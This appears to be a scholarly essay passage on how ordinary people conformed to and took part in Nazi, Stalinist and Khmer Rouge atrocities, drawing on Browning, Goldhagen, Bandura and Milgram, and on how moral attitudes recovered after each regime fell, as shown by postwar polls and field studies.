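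Historians depend on survivors, most of whom spoke after the regime had fallen, when nobody had a reason to admit having believed in it. Survivors describe many secret acts of loyalty to the old rules, such as sharing stolen rice or praying in silence. Historians cannot determine from these accounts what proportion of villagers accepted the new rules, even for the first few months.

### Whether conformity turns into belief

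A 1959 experiment suggests that people can come to believe what they say under pressure, but that strong pressure changes their beliefs less than weak pressure does. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students a dull task and paid them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, students paid 20 dollars to lie rated the task −0.05, close to the −0.45 given by students who told no lie. Those paid one dollar rated it +1.35. Festinger argued that 20 dollars was reason enough to lie, whereas students who lied for one dollar reduced their discomfort by deciding that the task had been interesting.

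If Festinger was right, terror should protect private beliefs in a way that small rewards do not. A man who salutes because he fears a camp knows why he is saluting, but one who joins a Nazi association to improve his chances of promotion has a weaker excuse and may persuade himself that the party has a point. However, a 2024 replication of this line of research, with about 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories, did not support Festinger's explanation. People who felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own opinion changed their views no more than people who had no choice. Both groups ended up somewhat closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral, so arguing for a view may shift people a little, whatever their reason for doing so. None of these experiments lasted years or involved a real threat.

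The historical evidence is mixed too. The change in the Social Democrats' reports between 1935 and 1936 looks as if people had come to believe what they at first only went along with, but propaganda could have caused it, or the informants may have become more realistic. Humanity in Action's *Berlin* (2013) warns that it would be hard to prove that many of the people who opposed antisemitism before 1933 later changed their minds. But they clearly could no longer answer antisemites in public, as socialists, liberals and some Catholics had done under the republic.

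Kuran thinks the larger effect falls on the next generation. Parents who hide an opinion from the police often hide it from their children too, because children repeat things. The children then hear only the official view, and may sincerely believe what their parents only recited. This would fit Fulbrook's observation about the young. It would also fit an American survey of April 1948, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, in which antisemitism was especially marked among young Germans who had grown up entirely under the Nazis. But they had also attended Nazi schools, so their parents' silence was at most one cause. In Eastern Europe, forty years of enforced agreement with communism did not prevent huge crowds from turning against it within weeks in 1989.

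Conformity can also gradually weaken people's concern for others without changing their principles. Fulbrook notes that by the war years most Germans were losing touch with their former Jewish neighbours and worried far more about their own relatives. Someone who stopped visiting a Jewish friend in 1934 out of fear may have felt ashamed at the time. By the autumn of 1941 he might not have known where she lived, and her deportation would have meant no more to him than a stranger's.

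## How ordinary people came to take part

In the autumn of 1941 policemen from Hamburg guarded a confiscated Masonic lodge where the authorities were assembling the city's Jews for deportation. A few also escorted trains to Lodz, Riga and Minsk. In July 1942 men from the same unit shot about 1,500 Jews near the Polish village of Józefów, and several policemen remembered that some of the victims came from Hamburg and Bremen.

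Many people became perpetrators by small steps. Guarding a building looked like ordinary police work, and a policeman who had done it without objecting would have found it awkward to object to escorting a train. But policemen who shot children at point-blank range had done nothing close to that before, so small steps alone don't explain why they took part.

### The offer at Józefów

The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the Jozefow massacre from the post-war interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101. He writes in *One Day in Jozefow* (1991) that the battalion had about 500 men, mostly dockers, drivers, warehousemen and clerks whom the army considered too old for the front. Their average age was 39, so they had grown up before the Nazis took power. About a quarter belonged to the party.

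The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his officers about the task on 12 July 1942. One reserve lieutenant, who owned a timber business, said he could not take part in shooting women and children. He was allowed to escort the men selected for forced labour to Lublin instead. At dawn the next day, the other ranks learned what they had to do. Trapp, in tears, said he disliked the orders but that they came from above. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task.

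One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward too. Only two or three per cent of the battalion accepted the offer in front of their comrades.

More men dropped out during the day. Some asked their captain for other work and he refused, but others asked a sergeant, who put them on guard along the road. Some lingered around the trucks or deliberately fired past their victims. One asked to stop after he found he was shooting a mother from Kassel and her daughter. Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in 2024) that between 10 and 20 per cent of the battalion did not become killers.

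The men who refused suffered little for it. The lieutenant told Trapp he would take no part in further actions against Jews without an explicit order, and Trapp protected him. The lieutenant later returned to Hamburg and was promoted. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion. But one officer put a man in a firing squad because the man had not yet shot anyone, and even the lieutenant once led his men to a shooting when Trapp was not there to protect him.

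Most of the battalion went on to clear ghettos, load trains for the Treblinka killing centre and hunt for Jews hiding in the forests. Few of its members were punished. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Poland tried four of them in 1948 for killing Poles and sentenced two to death. A Hamburg court tried fourteen in 1967, but only five received prison terms, which later appeals reduced.

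### Why most of the men kept shooting

Defendants usually said that refusing would have meant a camp or execution. Browning replies that in hundreds of post-war trials, no defence lawyer documented a case of such punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Encouraging others to refuse, however, could lead to a court martial. The regime could tolerate a few men who privately stayed away, but not a man who might start a general refusal.

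Some men cared about their careers. One captain had such severe stomach cramps during the killings that he could hardly leave his bed, but he hid the illness to keep his command. A craftsman who did not shoot, by contrast, said he had his own business at home and did not care about promotion in the police.

Browning puts more weight on loyalty to the group. The battalion had to carry out the massacre whether or not a particular man took part, so anyone who stepped out was leaving an unpleasant job to his comrades. He also seemed to be criticising them, and in a foreign country he had nobody else to rely on. Most of the men who avoided shooting therefore said they were too weak to do it, not that it was wrong. This excuse made life easier for them, but it also confirmed the view that a strong man would have gone on shooting.

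Dividing up the work made later killings easier for the policemen. Auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war often did the most brutal work in the ghettos, and the victims died out of sight at Treblinka. Decades later, the policemen still spoke of Józefów with horror but described the deportations with little sense of responsibility.

Direct indoctrination seems to have mattered less. Browning looked at about 200 issues of the police's ideological circulars and found only two articles entirely about Jews. The more thorough pamphlets on race ended by urging readers to have more children. Years of propaganda had taught the men to see Jews as outsiders and enemies, but none of the surviving material prepared them to shoot women and children.

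### Goldhagen's reading of the same records

Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same interrogations for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached a very different conclusion. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) sets out the dispute. Goldhagen argues that most Germans had long shared an "eliminationist" antisemitism, the belief that Jews were dangerous and Germany had to be rid of them, and that the killers therefore thought the killing was just. He concludes that most other Germans would have done the same, since the killers were a fair sample of German society.

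Goldhagen has good evidence that many killers were willing. A member of Battalion 101 testified that so many men volunteered for firing squads that officers had to leave some behind. Policemen put up photographs of the killings and ordered copies. Browning knew of no other commander who had offered to excuse men from killing as openly as Trapp did, but Goldhagen reports that men in at least nine police battalions knew they did not have to kill.

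Goldhagen also describes a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. On the second day, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and treat them well. In three weeks the guards nevertheless killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish prisoners. Fear and obedience cannot explain killing against orders, and the choice of victims is very hard to explain without antisemitism.

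Browning's best reply is that Goldhagen's choice of evidence made the perpetrators look uniformly eager. Goldhagen excluded testimony in which they excused themselves unless something else corroborated it. This guards against lies, but it also removes most evidence of reluctance. One policeman first denied almost everything, then came back uninvited two days later to describe how he had deliberately missed his fourth victim, run into the woods and vomited. He might have been lying, but then it is hard to explain why he came back.

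Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked as an interpreter at a German police post in the Belorussian town of Mir. He too described differences between the Germans, though he had no reason to excuse them. He reported that three of the thirteen never joined expeditions against Jews and that nobody bothered them about it. He called the second-in-command a beast, but thought others considered the killing dirty.

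Browning also points to fourteen young men from Luxembourg who served in Battalion 101 and had not grown up with German antisemitism. He believes they took part in the killing much as the Germans did. This is weaker evidence, because only one German witness described their role in detail, and Browning has to infer much of the rest from what the Luxembourgers left out of their memoirs. The battalion's killing of Poles is stronger evidence. In January 1943 some of its men, on their way to the cinema, shot a dozen or more elderly Polish villagers, mostly women.

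The records support Goldhagen's claims that the killers had choices and that many were zealous and cruel, but not his claim that nearly all of them shared one murderous conviction. The actions of men in an armed unit abroad, under orders and among comrades, also do not show what Germans at home wanted. Browning may still underestimate antisemitism, because interrogators rarely asked about it and suspects had good reason not to mention it. Under West German law, racial hatred was a "base motive" that could qualify a killing as murder.

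### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura tried to explain how people can do harm without giving up their moral standards. He argued that these standards restrain people only when activated. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he describes eight ways people stop their standards from applying to what they are doing, which he calls "moral disengagement". *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) groups these by whether they change how people see the act, its effects, their own responsibility or the victim.

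The table gives a documented case of each.

| Device | How it works | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm seems to serve a good purpose | A policeman at Józefów told himself that shooting orphaned children was merciful |
| Euphemism | A neutral name hides the act | NKVD officials counted people to be shot as the "first category" |
| Favourable comparison | Worse acts make this one look acceptable | Trapp reminded his men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany |
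| Displaced responsibility | The blame belongs to a superior | Trapp complained bitterly all day but said that "orders were orders" |
| Diffused responsibility | Many people share the task, so nobody feels responsible | Policemen who surrounded ghettos said they had only been in the cordon |
| Ignored consequences | The harm stays out of sight or mind | The same policemen loaded trains but did not see the gassing at Treblinka |
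| Dehumanisation | The victim does not count as a person | A perpetrator testified that his comrades had not regarded Jews as human |
| Blaming the victim | The victim seems to deserve it | A policeman said he had believed that Jews caused Germany's decline after 1918 |

*Reserve Police Battalion 101 and the Jozefow Massacre* (Lewis, 1997) includes the testimony of a 35-year-old metalworker from Bremerhaven. His neighbour shot the mothers, and he then shot only the children, reasoning that the children could not live without their mothers. He said this was supposed to soothe his conscience. He evidently still had a conscience, but he used it to decide whom to shoot, even though he could have asked to stop.

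Most such statements date from years after the killing. A man might have told himself these things beforehand, which would help explain why he could do it, or invented them later to live with what he had done. Trapp's remark about the bombing is better evidence, since he made it before the shooting began.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961–62 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks in what they thought was a study of learning. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In one standard version, about two-thirds continued to the strongest shock. Browning notes how much obedience varied with the circumstances. It fell to 40 per cent when participants could see as well as hear the victim, and to 30 per cent when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. When other supposed participants refused to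 continue, 90 per cent refused too. But when someone else gave the shocks and the participant only did a supporting task, nearly everyone obeyed.

Milgram thought that people in a hierarchy come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have since argued that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science. They point out that the experimenter's most direct order, which told participants they had no other choice, worked badly. In a partial replication by Jerry Burger, nobody who heard that order continued.

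This reinterpretation fits eager perpetrators better than Milgram's theory does. It is less convincing for policemen who wept or vomited, unless the cause they identified with was their own unit. The experiments are also limited evidence about murder, because the experimenter assured participants that the shocks would do no lasting damage, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real.

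### Soviet activists and arrest quotas

In November 1929 the Soviet Communist Party called for 25,000 industrial workers to help collectivise the villages. More than 70,000 volunteered and about 27,000 went. Food was short in the towns, and newspapers blamed kulaks for hoarding it, so a factory worker could see the journey as a way to feed his family and defend the revolution. He might start by chairing a meeting and listing a household's property, and soon be helping to evict that household. Lev Kopelev, who had come to the villages to work on a newspaper, later joined searches for hidden grain. Party members who showed pity risked expulsion, which could end their careers but in 1930 seldom led to their deaths.

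The officers who carried out the terror of 1937–38 worked under greater pressure. Gregory's *The Great Terror* describes how the NKVD organised the killing through Order 00447, which set regional quotas. Stalin had first given 65 regions five days to prepare lists of enemies. The quotas then required about 883 executions and 2,240 prison sentences every working day for four months.

NKVD teams arrested the suspects, interrogated them and shot those condemned to death. Three-member panels called troikas approved the sentences without ever seeing the accused. The Leningrad troika condemned 658 people in a single day. The order also required interrogators to uncover each prisoner's "criminal ties", so every arrest could lead to several more.

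*Mass Repressions* (Ezhov, 1937), the order from the NKVD's chief, gave the Moscow region a quota of 5,000 executions and 30,000 sentences to camps or prisons. Regional officials asked for higher quotas partly because, according to Gregory, they concluded that failing to ask would look like slackness, or even the act of an enemy. *Dealing with “Anti-Soviet Elements”* (Bukovsky Archive, 2017) records that the party leadership raised the quotas for 22 republics and regions in January 1938. The system therefore rewarded officials for finding more victims, whether or not they believed the victims were guilty.

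Gregory thinks most NKVD officers knew they were doing wrong, since they had forced the confessions themselves. But an officer could know that a confession was false and still believe that a former kulak was dangerous.

Officers also had reason to fear for themselves. The Perpetrator Studies Network's *The Question of the Perpetrator in Soviet History* (2022) summarises an article in which the historian Lynne Viola stresses how easily Soviet perpetrators could become victims. When Stalin ended the mass operations in November 1938, he blamed the NKVD for their excesses. The police arrested 937 NKVD employees, and the agency's former chief, Nikolai Ezhov, was shot in 1940. A review of Viola's book *Stalinist Perpetrators on Trial* (2018) calls this the "purge of the purgers", but most of the people who carried out the terror went unpunished.

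### Guards and interrogators in Cambodia

The anthropologist Alexander Hinton interviewed survivors and former Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in the mid-1990s. In *Why Did They Kill?* (2005), he describes Lor, a former guard at the S-21 prison. Others accused him of killing some 2,000 prisoners, but he admitted to killing only one or two. Lor said that his superior asked whether he had ever dared to kill anyone, then told him to fetch a prisoner and try it once. Refusing would have suggested that he could not "cut off his heart", the Khmer Rouge phrase for suppressing feelings that interfered with revolutionary duty.

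Hinton argues that the Khmer Rouge built on ideas Cambodians already knew, such as keeping face before a superior, loyalty to a patron and taking revenge out of proportion to an injury. Cadres encouraged poor peasants to see their poverty as a wrong the rich had done to them. The familiar ideas help explain why this message made sense to the peasants. But Cambodians had held the same ideas in peaceful times, so the ideas alone cannot explain the killing.

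S-21 divided its work among guards, interrogators, clerks, photographers and a unit that carried out arrests and executions. Staff who made mistakes, or whose patrons fell from favour, could become prisoners, and well over a hundred did. A tribunal set up by Cambodia and the United Nations convicted the prison's commander, Duch, in 2010. The judges accepted that he had worked in a climate of fear but rejected duress as a defence because he had willingly helped run the system of terror he said threatened him. Appeal judges raised his sentence from 35 years to life in 2012.

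The tribunal's reasoning is convincing for Duch, who trained interrogators and ordered executions. It would be much harsher if applied to a sixteen-year-old guard who had seen colleagues disappear into the cells. Such a guard was in real danger, whereas Trapp had told his policemen they could step aside.

### Glover on what restrains cruelty

The philosopher Jonathan Glover argues in *Humanity* (1999) that three things besides self-interest normally hold people back from cruelty: sympathy for others, respect for other people's dignity, and a moral identity, which is a sense of the kind of person they are or want to be. He gives the example of George Orwell, who in the Spanish Civil War could not bring himself to shoot an enemy soldier running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man looked too much like a fellow human being.

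All three regimes weakened sympathy for their victims by keeping them at a distance or giving people reasons to suppress what they felt. The Germans deported Jews by train to die elsewhere. Kopelev told himself that pity for starving peasants was weakness, and Khmer Rouge cadres treated grief for an executed relative as sympathy with the enemy.

Totalitarian regimes also took away their victims' dignity, which made it harder for others to respect them. The Nazis transported Jews in filthy goods wagons and forced them to undress before killing them. Franz Stangl, the commandant of Treblinka, told the journalist Gitta Sereny that the humiliation prepared the men who had to carry out the killing. Soviet officials took kulaks' coats and boots before deporting them, and prisoners at S-21, a Khmer Rouge prison, needed permission even to change position.

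Moral identity is the most complicated of Glover's three restraints, because it can also encourage cruelty. A policeman at Józefów could see himself as a reliable comrade, a Soviet activist as a hard Bolshevik, and a young Khmer Rouge guard as someone worthy of the revolution's trust. Each then had to be cruel to live up to that image. Sympathy also persisted. Most of the policemen at Józefów disobeyed orders by avoiding shooting infants during the round-up, but then guarded or shot the mothers.

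### How many people the regimes needed

Only a small share of each population took part directly in the killing. Goldhagen estimates that more than 100,000 Germans helped exterminate the Jews, or at least 0.13 per cent of a population of about 80 million. German investigators have catalogued more than 333,000 people who served in camps, ghettos, execution squads and similar institutions. That number equals about 0.4 per cent of the German population, but not all of these people were German.

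The Soviet share was smaller still. Petrov (2001), in *Les transformations du personnel des organes de sécurité soviétiques, 1922-1953*, counts 23,857 state security staff outside the central office in March 1937, or about one for every 6,800 people. Even twice that many staff would have averaged some 30 arrests each during the terror. Interfax's *Memorial publishes on its site list of almost 40,000 NKVD officials* (2016) reports that 39,950 people held state security ranks at some point between 1935 and early 1941. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge had perhaps 70,000 soldiers in 1975, a little under one per cent of the population, and many of them never executed anyone.

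Far more people cooperated without killing than took part in killing. The German railways employed about 1.4 million people in 1942, nearly two per cent of the population, though most never handled a deportation train. Clerks registered Jews and sold their furniture, and ordinary policemen guarded assembly points. The Soviet Communist Party had about two million members and candidates in 1937, and the terror also relied on people outside it, such as passport clerks and train drivers. In Cambodia, if each group of ten workers had a leader who reported on the others, about a tenth of working adults helped to control their neighbours. Nobody has a reliable total for any of the three countries, but several per cent of adults is a cautious guess for Germany and the Soviet Union.

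This is why a few refusals made so little difference. If a unit has *n* members, the job needs *k* of them and a fraction *q* refuses, the unit can still do it as long as

(1 − *q*)*n* ≥ *k*

If the massacre needed 200 of Trapp's 500 men to shoot, the other 300 (60 per cent) could have refused without stopping it. Supporting tasks needed more people, but fewer of those people had to face what they were contributing to, much like Milgram's participants who did not give the shocks themselves. Bandura similarly describes otherwise considerate people who each perform one small part of a destructive enterprise.

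The regimes could replace almost any individual clerk, driver or guard, but they could not have operated without most of them, because machines could not yet do such work. German railway workers never held a general strike. One would have stopped the deportation trains within days, though the strikers would have risked far worse than a policeman who asked to be excused.

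## Moral attitudes after the regimes fell

Allied armies defeated Germany in May 1945, and Vietnamese troops took Phnom Penh in January 1979. Stalin died in office in March 1953, and his party stayed in power for another 38 years. None of the three regimes was ended by a popular uprising. People could then say and do things that had recently been dangerous, and what they said and did is some evidence of what they had believed all along. A Cambodian who had gone on praying in secret could return to a temple as soon as one reopened, whereas someone who had stopped believing would probably need years and a teacher to believe again. But each new government had its own rewards and penalties. A German who condemned Hitler in 1946 might have been telling the Americans what they wanted to hear.

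### What Germans told American interviewers

The American military government began polling Germans in its zone, mostly in the south, in October 1945. *Public opinion in occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) summarises nearly 200 of its reports. Pollsters repeatedly asked, "Was National Socialism a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out?" According to German History in Documents and Images, an average of 47 per cent chose "good idea" in eleven surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, 41 per cent chose "bad idea" and 12 per cent had no opinion. The share choosing "good idea" reached 55 per cent in August 1947 and stayed near that level for the rest of the occupation.

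Nazism did not become much more popular under the occupation, however. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)* reports that an average of 52 per cent called it a good idea in 1947, only two points more than in 1945. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what the idea was. In a 1966 poll, 44 per cent of West German students could think of something positive about Hitler and the Third Reich, and most of those mentioned the end of the economic crisis. Many of those who called Nazism a good idea in 1947 may also have been thinking of jobs. Even so, they called it good after learning about the camps, and the share who did so was highest, at 68 per cent, among people under 30.

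In an American survey of 1,470 people in the US zone of Germany, reported in August 1946, interviewers read out a statement that the extermination of Jews, Poles and other "non-Aryans" had been "not necessary" for German security, and 37 per cent disagreed. Later writers have often misstated this result. Tony Judt's *Postwar* (2005), for example, presents 37 per cent of Germans as believing that the extermination had been necessary. To condemn the killing, respondents had to agree with a negative sentence, which is easy to get wrong. Only 10 per cent agreed that a "pure German" who married a non-Aryan should be condemned. It is hard to believe that more than three times as many people approved of extermination as objected to intermarriage, so the true share was probably well below 37 per cent.

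A third of respondents agreed with a simpler item in that survey, which said that Jews should not have the same rights as "Aryans". This result is more informative because respondents had nothing to gain by saying so to an occupying army's interviewers. It also fits the secret reports of the 1930s, which described wide acceptance of excluding Jews and much less of violence against them.

The surveys contain one useful check on candour. Interviewers asked half of a sample whether they had agreed before the war that "international Jewry" alone would profit from it. They asked the other half the same question but attributed the claim to Hitler. Agreement was 14 per cent without his name and 11 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. If many people had been trying to hide their Nazi sympathies, Hitler's name should have reduced agreement more. Answers about Hitler himself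 are less believable. Only 12 per cent said they had trusted him to the end of the war, and 35 per cent said they never had.

In December 1946 the Americans used eight questions to sort about 3,000 people by their attitude to Jews. They classified 18 per cent as intense anti-Semites, 21 per cent as anti-Semites and 22 per cent as racists. By April 1948 the share of intense anti-Semites had fallen to 14 per cent and that of anti-Semites to 19 per cent, but the share of racists had risen to 26 per cent. These totals depend heavily on the method. By another estimate from the 1948 survey, about two in ten people were clearly anti-Semitic, three in ten were indifferent and just over half were not anti-Semitic.

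Most Germans in the American zone accepted that great crimes had taken place. In December 1946, 59 per cent agreed that Germany had tortured and murdered millions of helpless Europeans, and 63 per cent thought the German people were at least partly to blame for the regime's acts because they had supported it. After the main Nuremberg trial, 55 per cent called the sentences just and 21 per cent found them too mild. The rule against murder had evidently survived twelve years of Nazi government, or had come back within months. The belief that Jews were equal citizens had recovered far less, and before 1933 it had been much weaker than the rule against murder.

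### Denazification

The Allies tried to remove Nazis from positions of influence, a policy they called denazification. In the American zone this meant checking the records of some 13 million people and dealing with about 3.5 million cases. By the start of 1947 the Americans had dismissed 292,089 people from public or important private posts and barred another 81,673.

In March 1946, 57 per cent of Germans were satisfied with how the Americans were carrying out denazification, but the figure fell to 34 per cent by December and 17 per cent in 1949. Even in 1949, two-thirds still thought that people who had furthered Nazism should be held responsible. Germans' most common complaint was that the tribunals treated minor party members more harshly than important ones. This complaint had some basis, because the authorities left many of the most serious cases until last, by which time they were losing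 interest in punishment.

Local officials could also make denazification meaningless. Voigtländer and Voth describe the Bavarian district of Wolfratshausen, where 8,000 of the 40,000 inhabitants had belonged to the Nazi Party. The district head and his associate stamped every questionnaire "nothing prejudicial known". By 1948 more than 80 per cent of the civil servants whom the Americans had dismissed were back in their posts. In 1951, 94 per cent of Bavaria's judges and prosecutors were former Nazis.

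The Nazis had changed German institutions by expelling people and keeping them out. The Allies also expelled people, but soon let most of them return. The returning judges nevertheless applied democratic law, more or less, just as they had applied Nazi law. Many had probably joined the party to advance their careers, and after 1949 their careers depended on serving a democracy. Officials who adapt to whoever is in charge make moral regression easier, but they also make it easier to reverse under better rulers.

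### West German opinion after 1949

Support for Hitler fell slowly. Merritt and Merritt collect later polls in which West Germans answered comparable questions years apart.

| View | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler did more for Germany than any other statesman | 10% (1950) | 2% (1967) |
| Without the war, Hitler would have been one of Germany's greatest statesmen | 48% (1955) | 32% (1967) |
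| Would vote again for a man like Hitler | 14% (1953) | 6% (1968) |

The answers to the second question reveal the most about morality. Setting the war aside, nearly half of West Germans in 1955 still admired a man who, before the war began, had abolished elections and stripped Jews of their citizenship. They apparently objected to Hitler because he had led them into a disaster.

Prosperity seems to have done much to reduce West Germans' nostalgia for the Nazi years. In 1951 the Institut für Demoskopie, a West German pollster, asked when in the century Germany had been best off. About 42 per cent chose the Nazi years before the war and only 2 per cent chose the present. By 1963, after a decade of rapid growth, 10 per cent chose the Nazi years and more than 60 per cent chose the present. The trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961 and the Frankfurt trial of Auschwitz staff in 1963–65 also made the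 Nazi murders harder to ignore. Even so, in 1966, 58 per cent of West Germans thought it was time to stop discussing German war crimes.

Hostility to Jews declined more slowly than admiration for Hitler. Voigtländer and Voth report that surveys classed about a third of West Germans as anti-Semitic in the early 1950s, and that similar figures recurred into the 1970s. In a 1989 survey, 14 per cent fell into the most hostile categories, but only 46 per cent were classed as not anti-Semitic. Public anti-Semitism had become taboo by then, so some people probably hid their views, and private hostility may have declined less than the poll figures did.

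Some of the Nazis' other victims waited longer for equal standing. In 1956 West Germany's highest civil court denied that the deportation of Roma before 1943 had been racial persecution. It attributed the deportations to their supposed criminal tendencies, much as the Nazi police had done. Parliament kept the Nazis' harsher version of the law against male homosexuality until 1969, and courts convicted around 50,000 men under it. Prejudice against both groups was older than the Nazis, and no foreign government pressed West Germany very hard on their behalf.

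### Where antisemitism persisted

In their 2012 working paper, Voigtländer and Voth also asked whether antisemitism persisted in the same places. They ranked the surveyed towns by past votes for antisemitic parties and the Nazis. The share of committed antisemites was about two percentage points, or 50%, higher in the third of towns with the most such votes than in the third with the fewest. The link was weaker in places that had taken in many Germans expelled from eastern Europe after the war, which suggests that established neighbours had helped sustain local attitudes.

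In *Hatred transformed*, Voth and Voigtländer (2012) compare antisemitism across Germany's four occupation zones. In 1996 and 2006 it was lower in the former British and Soviet zones than in the American and French ones, even after allowing for how people had voted before 1933. They attribute this to how each power handled denazification. The British concentrated on important Nazis, and many Germans in their zone thought they should do more. The Americans punished large numbers of minor members and made people visit concentration camps or watch films about them, which caused resentment. Voth and Voigtländer conclude that policies meant to change people's views may work best with low pressure and substantial public support.

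This is plausible, but four zones are very few cases. The zones differed in religion, industry and much else, and the Soviet zone spent four decades under a communist government. Bavaria's history also raises doubts. In December 1946 it had the smallest share of biased people of the three states in the American zone, and Merritt and Merritt's *OMGUS survey of trends in attitudes toward National Socialism* shows that in 1947 Bavarians were the most likely to call Nazism a bad idea. Yet by 1996–2006 Lower Bavaria had about three times the national share of committed anti-Semites. A slow backlash against the Americans might explain this, but then the zone's other two states, Hesse and Württemberg-Baden, should have had one too. Events long after 1949 may be responsible.

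Homola, Pereira and Tavits (2020) found in *Legacies of the Third Reich* that Germans who live nearer to former concentration camps are more intolerant of outsiders and more likely to support far-right parties. They suggest that people who saw prisoners suffering reduced their own discomfort by deciding that the prisoners deserved it, then passed this attitude on to their children. They add in WashU's *Study links present-day xenophobia, political intolerance to Third Reich* that the camps were part of the local economy, so neighbours could hardly avoid seeing what went on.

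Pepinsky, Goodman and Ziller, in *Modeling Spatial Heterogeneity and Historical Persistence*, reanalysed the data and think the result reflects differences between German states. Bavarians, for instance, are considerably more intolerant on average than people in neighbouring Baden-Württemberg, for reasons that may have nothing to do with camps. The critics therefore estimated

intolerance = *b* × distance to the nearest camp + personal and local characteristics + state

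If living near a camp increases intolerance, *b* should be negative. When the models included the state, and so compared people only with others in the same state, the negative relationship disappeared, and *b* became positive in five of nine models.

Homola and colleagues objected that modern states are a product of the post-war settlement, so adjusting for them could hide a real effect. They also reported that their finding held when they used pre-war states. Pepinsky and colleagues replied that many of the borders are older than the camps, and they found no effect with pre-war borders either. A result that depends so much on which borders researchers use is weak evidence. Nobody measured what the neighbours thought in 1945, and the idea that they passed their attitudes on to their grandchildren is a guess.

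### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Stalin's successors dismantled the terror themselves. Within weeks of his death they announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, few of them political. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, denounced Stalin in a closed speech to a party congress. He condemned the torture and execution of loyal communists but defended collectivisation and did not mention the famine. The party was beginning to recognise its own members as victims, but not the peasants it had starved. In March crowds in Tbilisi, the capital of Stalin's native Georgia, demonstrated in his defence, and troops shot a number of them dead.

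This gradual ending makes it hard to compare the Soviet Union with Germany, because there is no single date after which people were free. They could complain more openly in 1957 than in 1950, but they still risked prison for organising. By the late 1980s, when pollsters could ask frank questions, most adults had no memory of the terror. The war, urban growth and decades of censorship had also changed their attitudes.

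Researchers have therefore compared places instead. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (2019), Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov studied how Ukrainian communities behaved over the eight decades after the famine of 1932–33. Communities where more people had starved were more loyal to Moscow than others while Moscow could punish them, and more hostile when that threat weakened. This is what large-scale preference falsification would look like, with the famine making people both angrier and more careful. However, opposing Moscow is not the same as judging collectivisation to be morally wrong. Some of the opposition may have come from Ukrainian nationalism, which the famine could have strengthened.

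In *Stalin's Terror and the Long-Term Political Effects of Mass Repression* (2018), Zhukov and Roya Talibova found a different legacy. Using millions of arrest records, they showed that Russian communities with more arrests under Stalin had lower turnout in elections between 2003 and 2012. Railways had made it easier to send prisoners to the camps, so the researchers used the layout of the old network to separate the effect of repression from other local differences. They found a similar pattern in Ukraine. Lower turnout could mean distrust of the state, inherited caution or disgust with the candidates, and election returns don't show which.

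The same reticence affected what Russians knew and felt about Stalin. When pollsters asked people in 1989 to name the most outstanding figures of all time, 12 per cent named Stalin. When the Levada Center repeated the question in Russia in 2017, 38 per cent named him, more than any other figure. Probably few of them wanted a return to mass executions. Many associated Stalin with victory in the Second World War, and the government increasingly encouraged this association. In December 2021 Russia's supreme court ordered the closure of Memorial, the organisation that had done most to document his victims.

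### Cambodia after January 1979

In Cambodia, family life returned first. As Khmer Rouge control collapsed, people walked for weeks to reach their home villages and look for relatives. They went back to cooking and eating as families. Of the couples the Khmer Rouge had forced to marry, some separated and others stayed together, often because they had children. Trade revived almost as quickly. Cambodians bartered with rice and gold until the new government reissued money in 1980.

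Nobody had to teach people these things again, and the new rulers did not want all of them. The government that Vietnam installed was communist, and several of its leaders were former Khmer Rouge. It had villagers farm together in "solidarity groups" of ten to fifteen families, but within a few years most households in many areas were working their own plots. In 1989 the government recognised private rights to land. It also let Buddhism return under supervision. In September 1979 seven former monks took their vows again at an official ceremony in Phnom Penh, but for most of the next decade only men over fifty could be ordained. After the government dropped this rule in the late 1980s, the number of monks grew to about 50,000 by the end of the 1990s, not far below the pre-war figure.

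The anthropologist May Ebihara lived in the village of Svay in 1959–60 and returned three decades later. Of the villagers she had known who were still alive in 1975, about half had died under the Khmer Rouge. The survivors had rebuilt the temple, and relatives and friends were again helping each other farm. Jan Ovesen and colleagues were less hopeful, arguing in *When Every Household Is an Island* (1996) that Cambodians had few ties of obligation beyond close family. Critics replied that pre-war villages had never had much formal organisation either, so the Khmer Rouge may not have destroyed as much as the title implies.

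Eve Zucker, who did fieldwork in a highland community in 2002–03, shows in *Forest of Struggle* (2013) why recovery could be uneven even within a district. So many older people had died that few were left to teach the younger ones the proper rituals. Villagers also kept their distance from an old man who had been village chief in the early 1970s, because they believed he had given neighbours' names to the Khmer Rouge. They still thought betrayal was wrong but no longer trusted each other not to commit it.

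Statistical evidence also supports this. *State Repression, Exit, and Voice*, a working paper by Mathias Bühler and Andreas Madestam, compares areas that suffered more and less under the Khmer Rouge. It relies on the fact that the regime sent more forced labourers to places where good rains had raised rice yields. Four decades later, people in the harder-hit areas voted more for the opposition and supported democratic values more strongly. Living through the terror, or growing up among people who had, therefore does not seem to have made Cambodians more willing to accept tyranny. However, people in the harder-hit areas also trusted others less and took less part in community life.

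### How much depended on outside force

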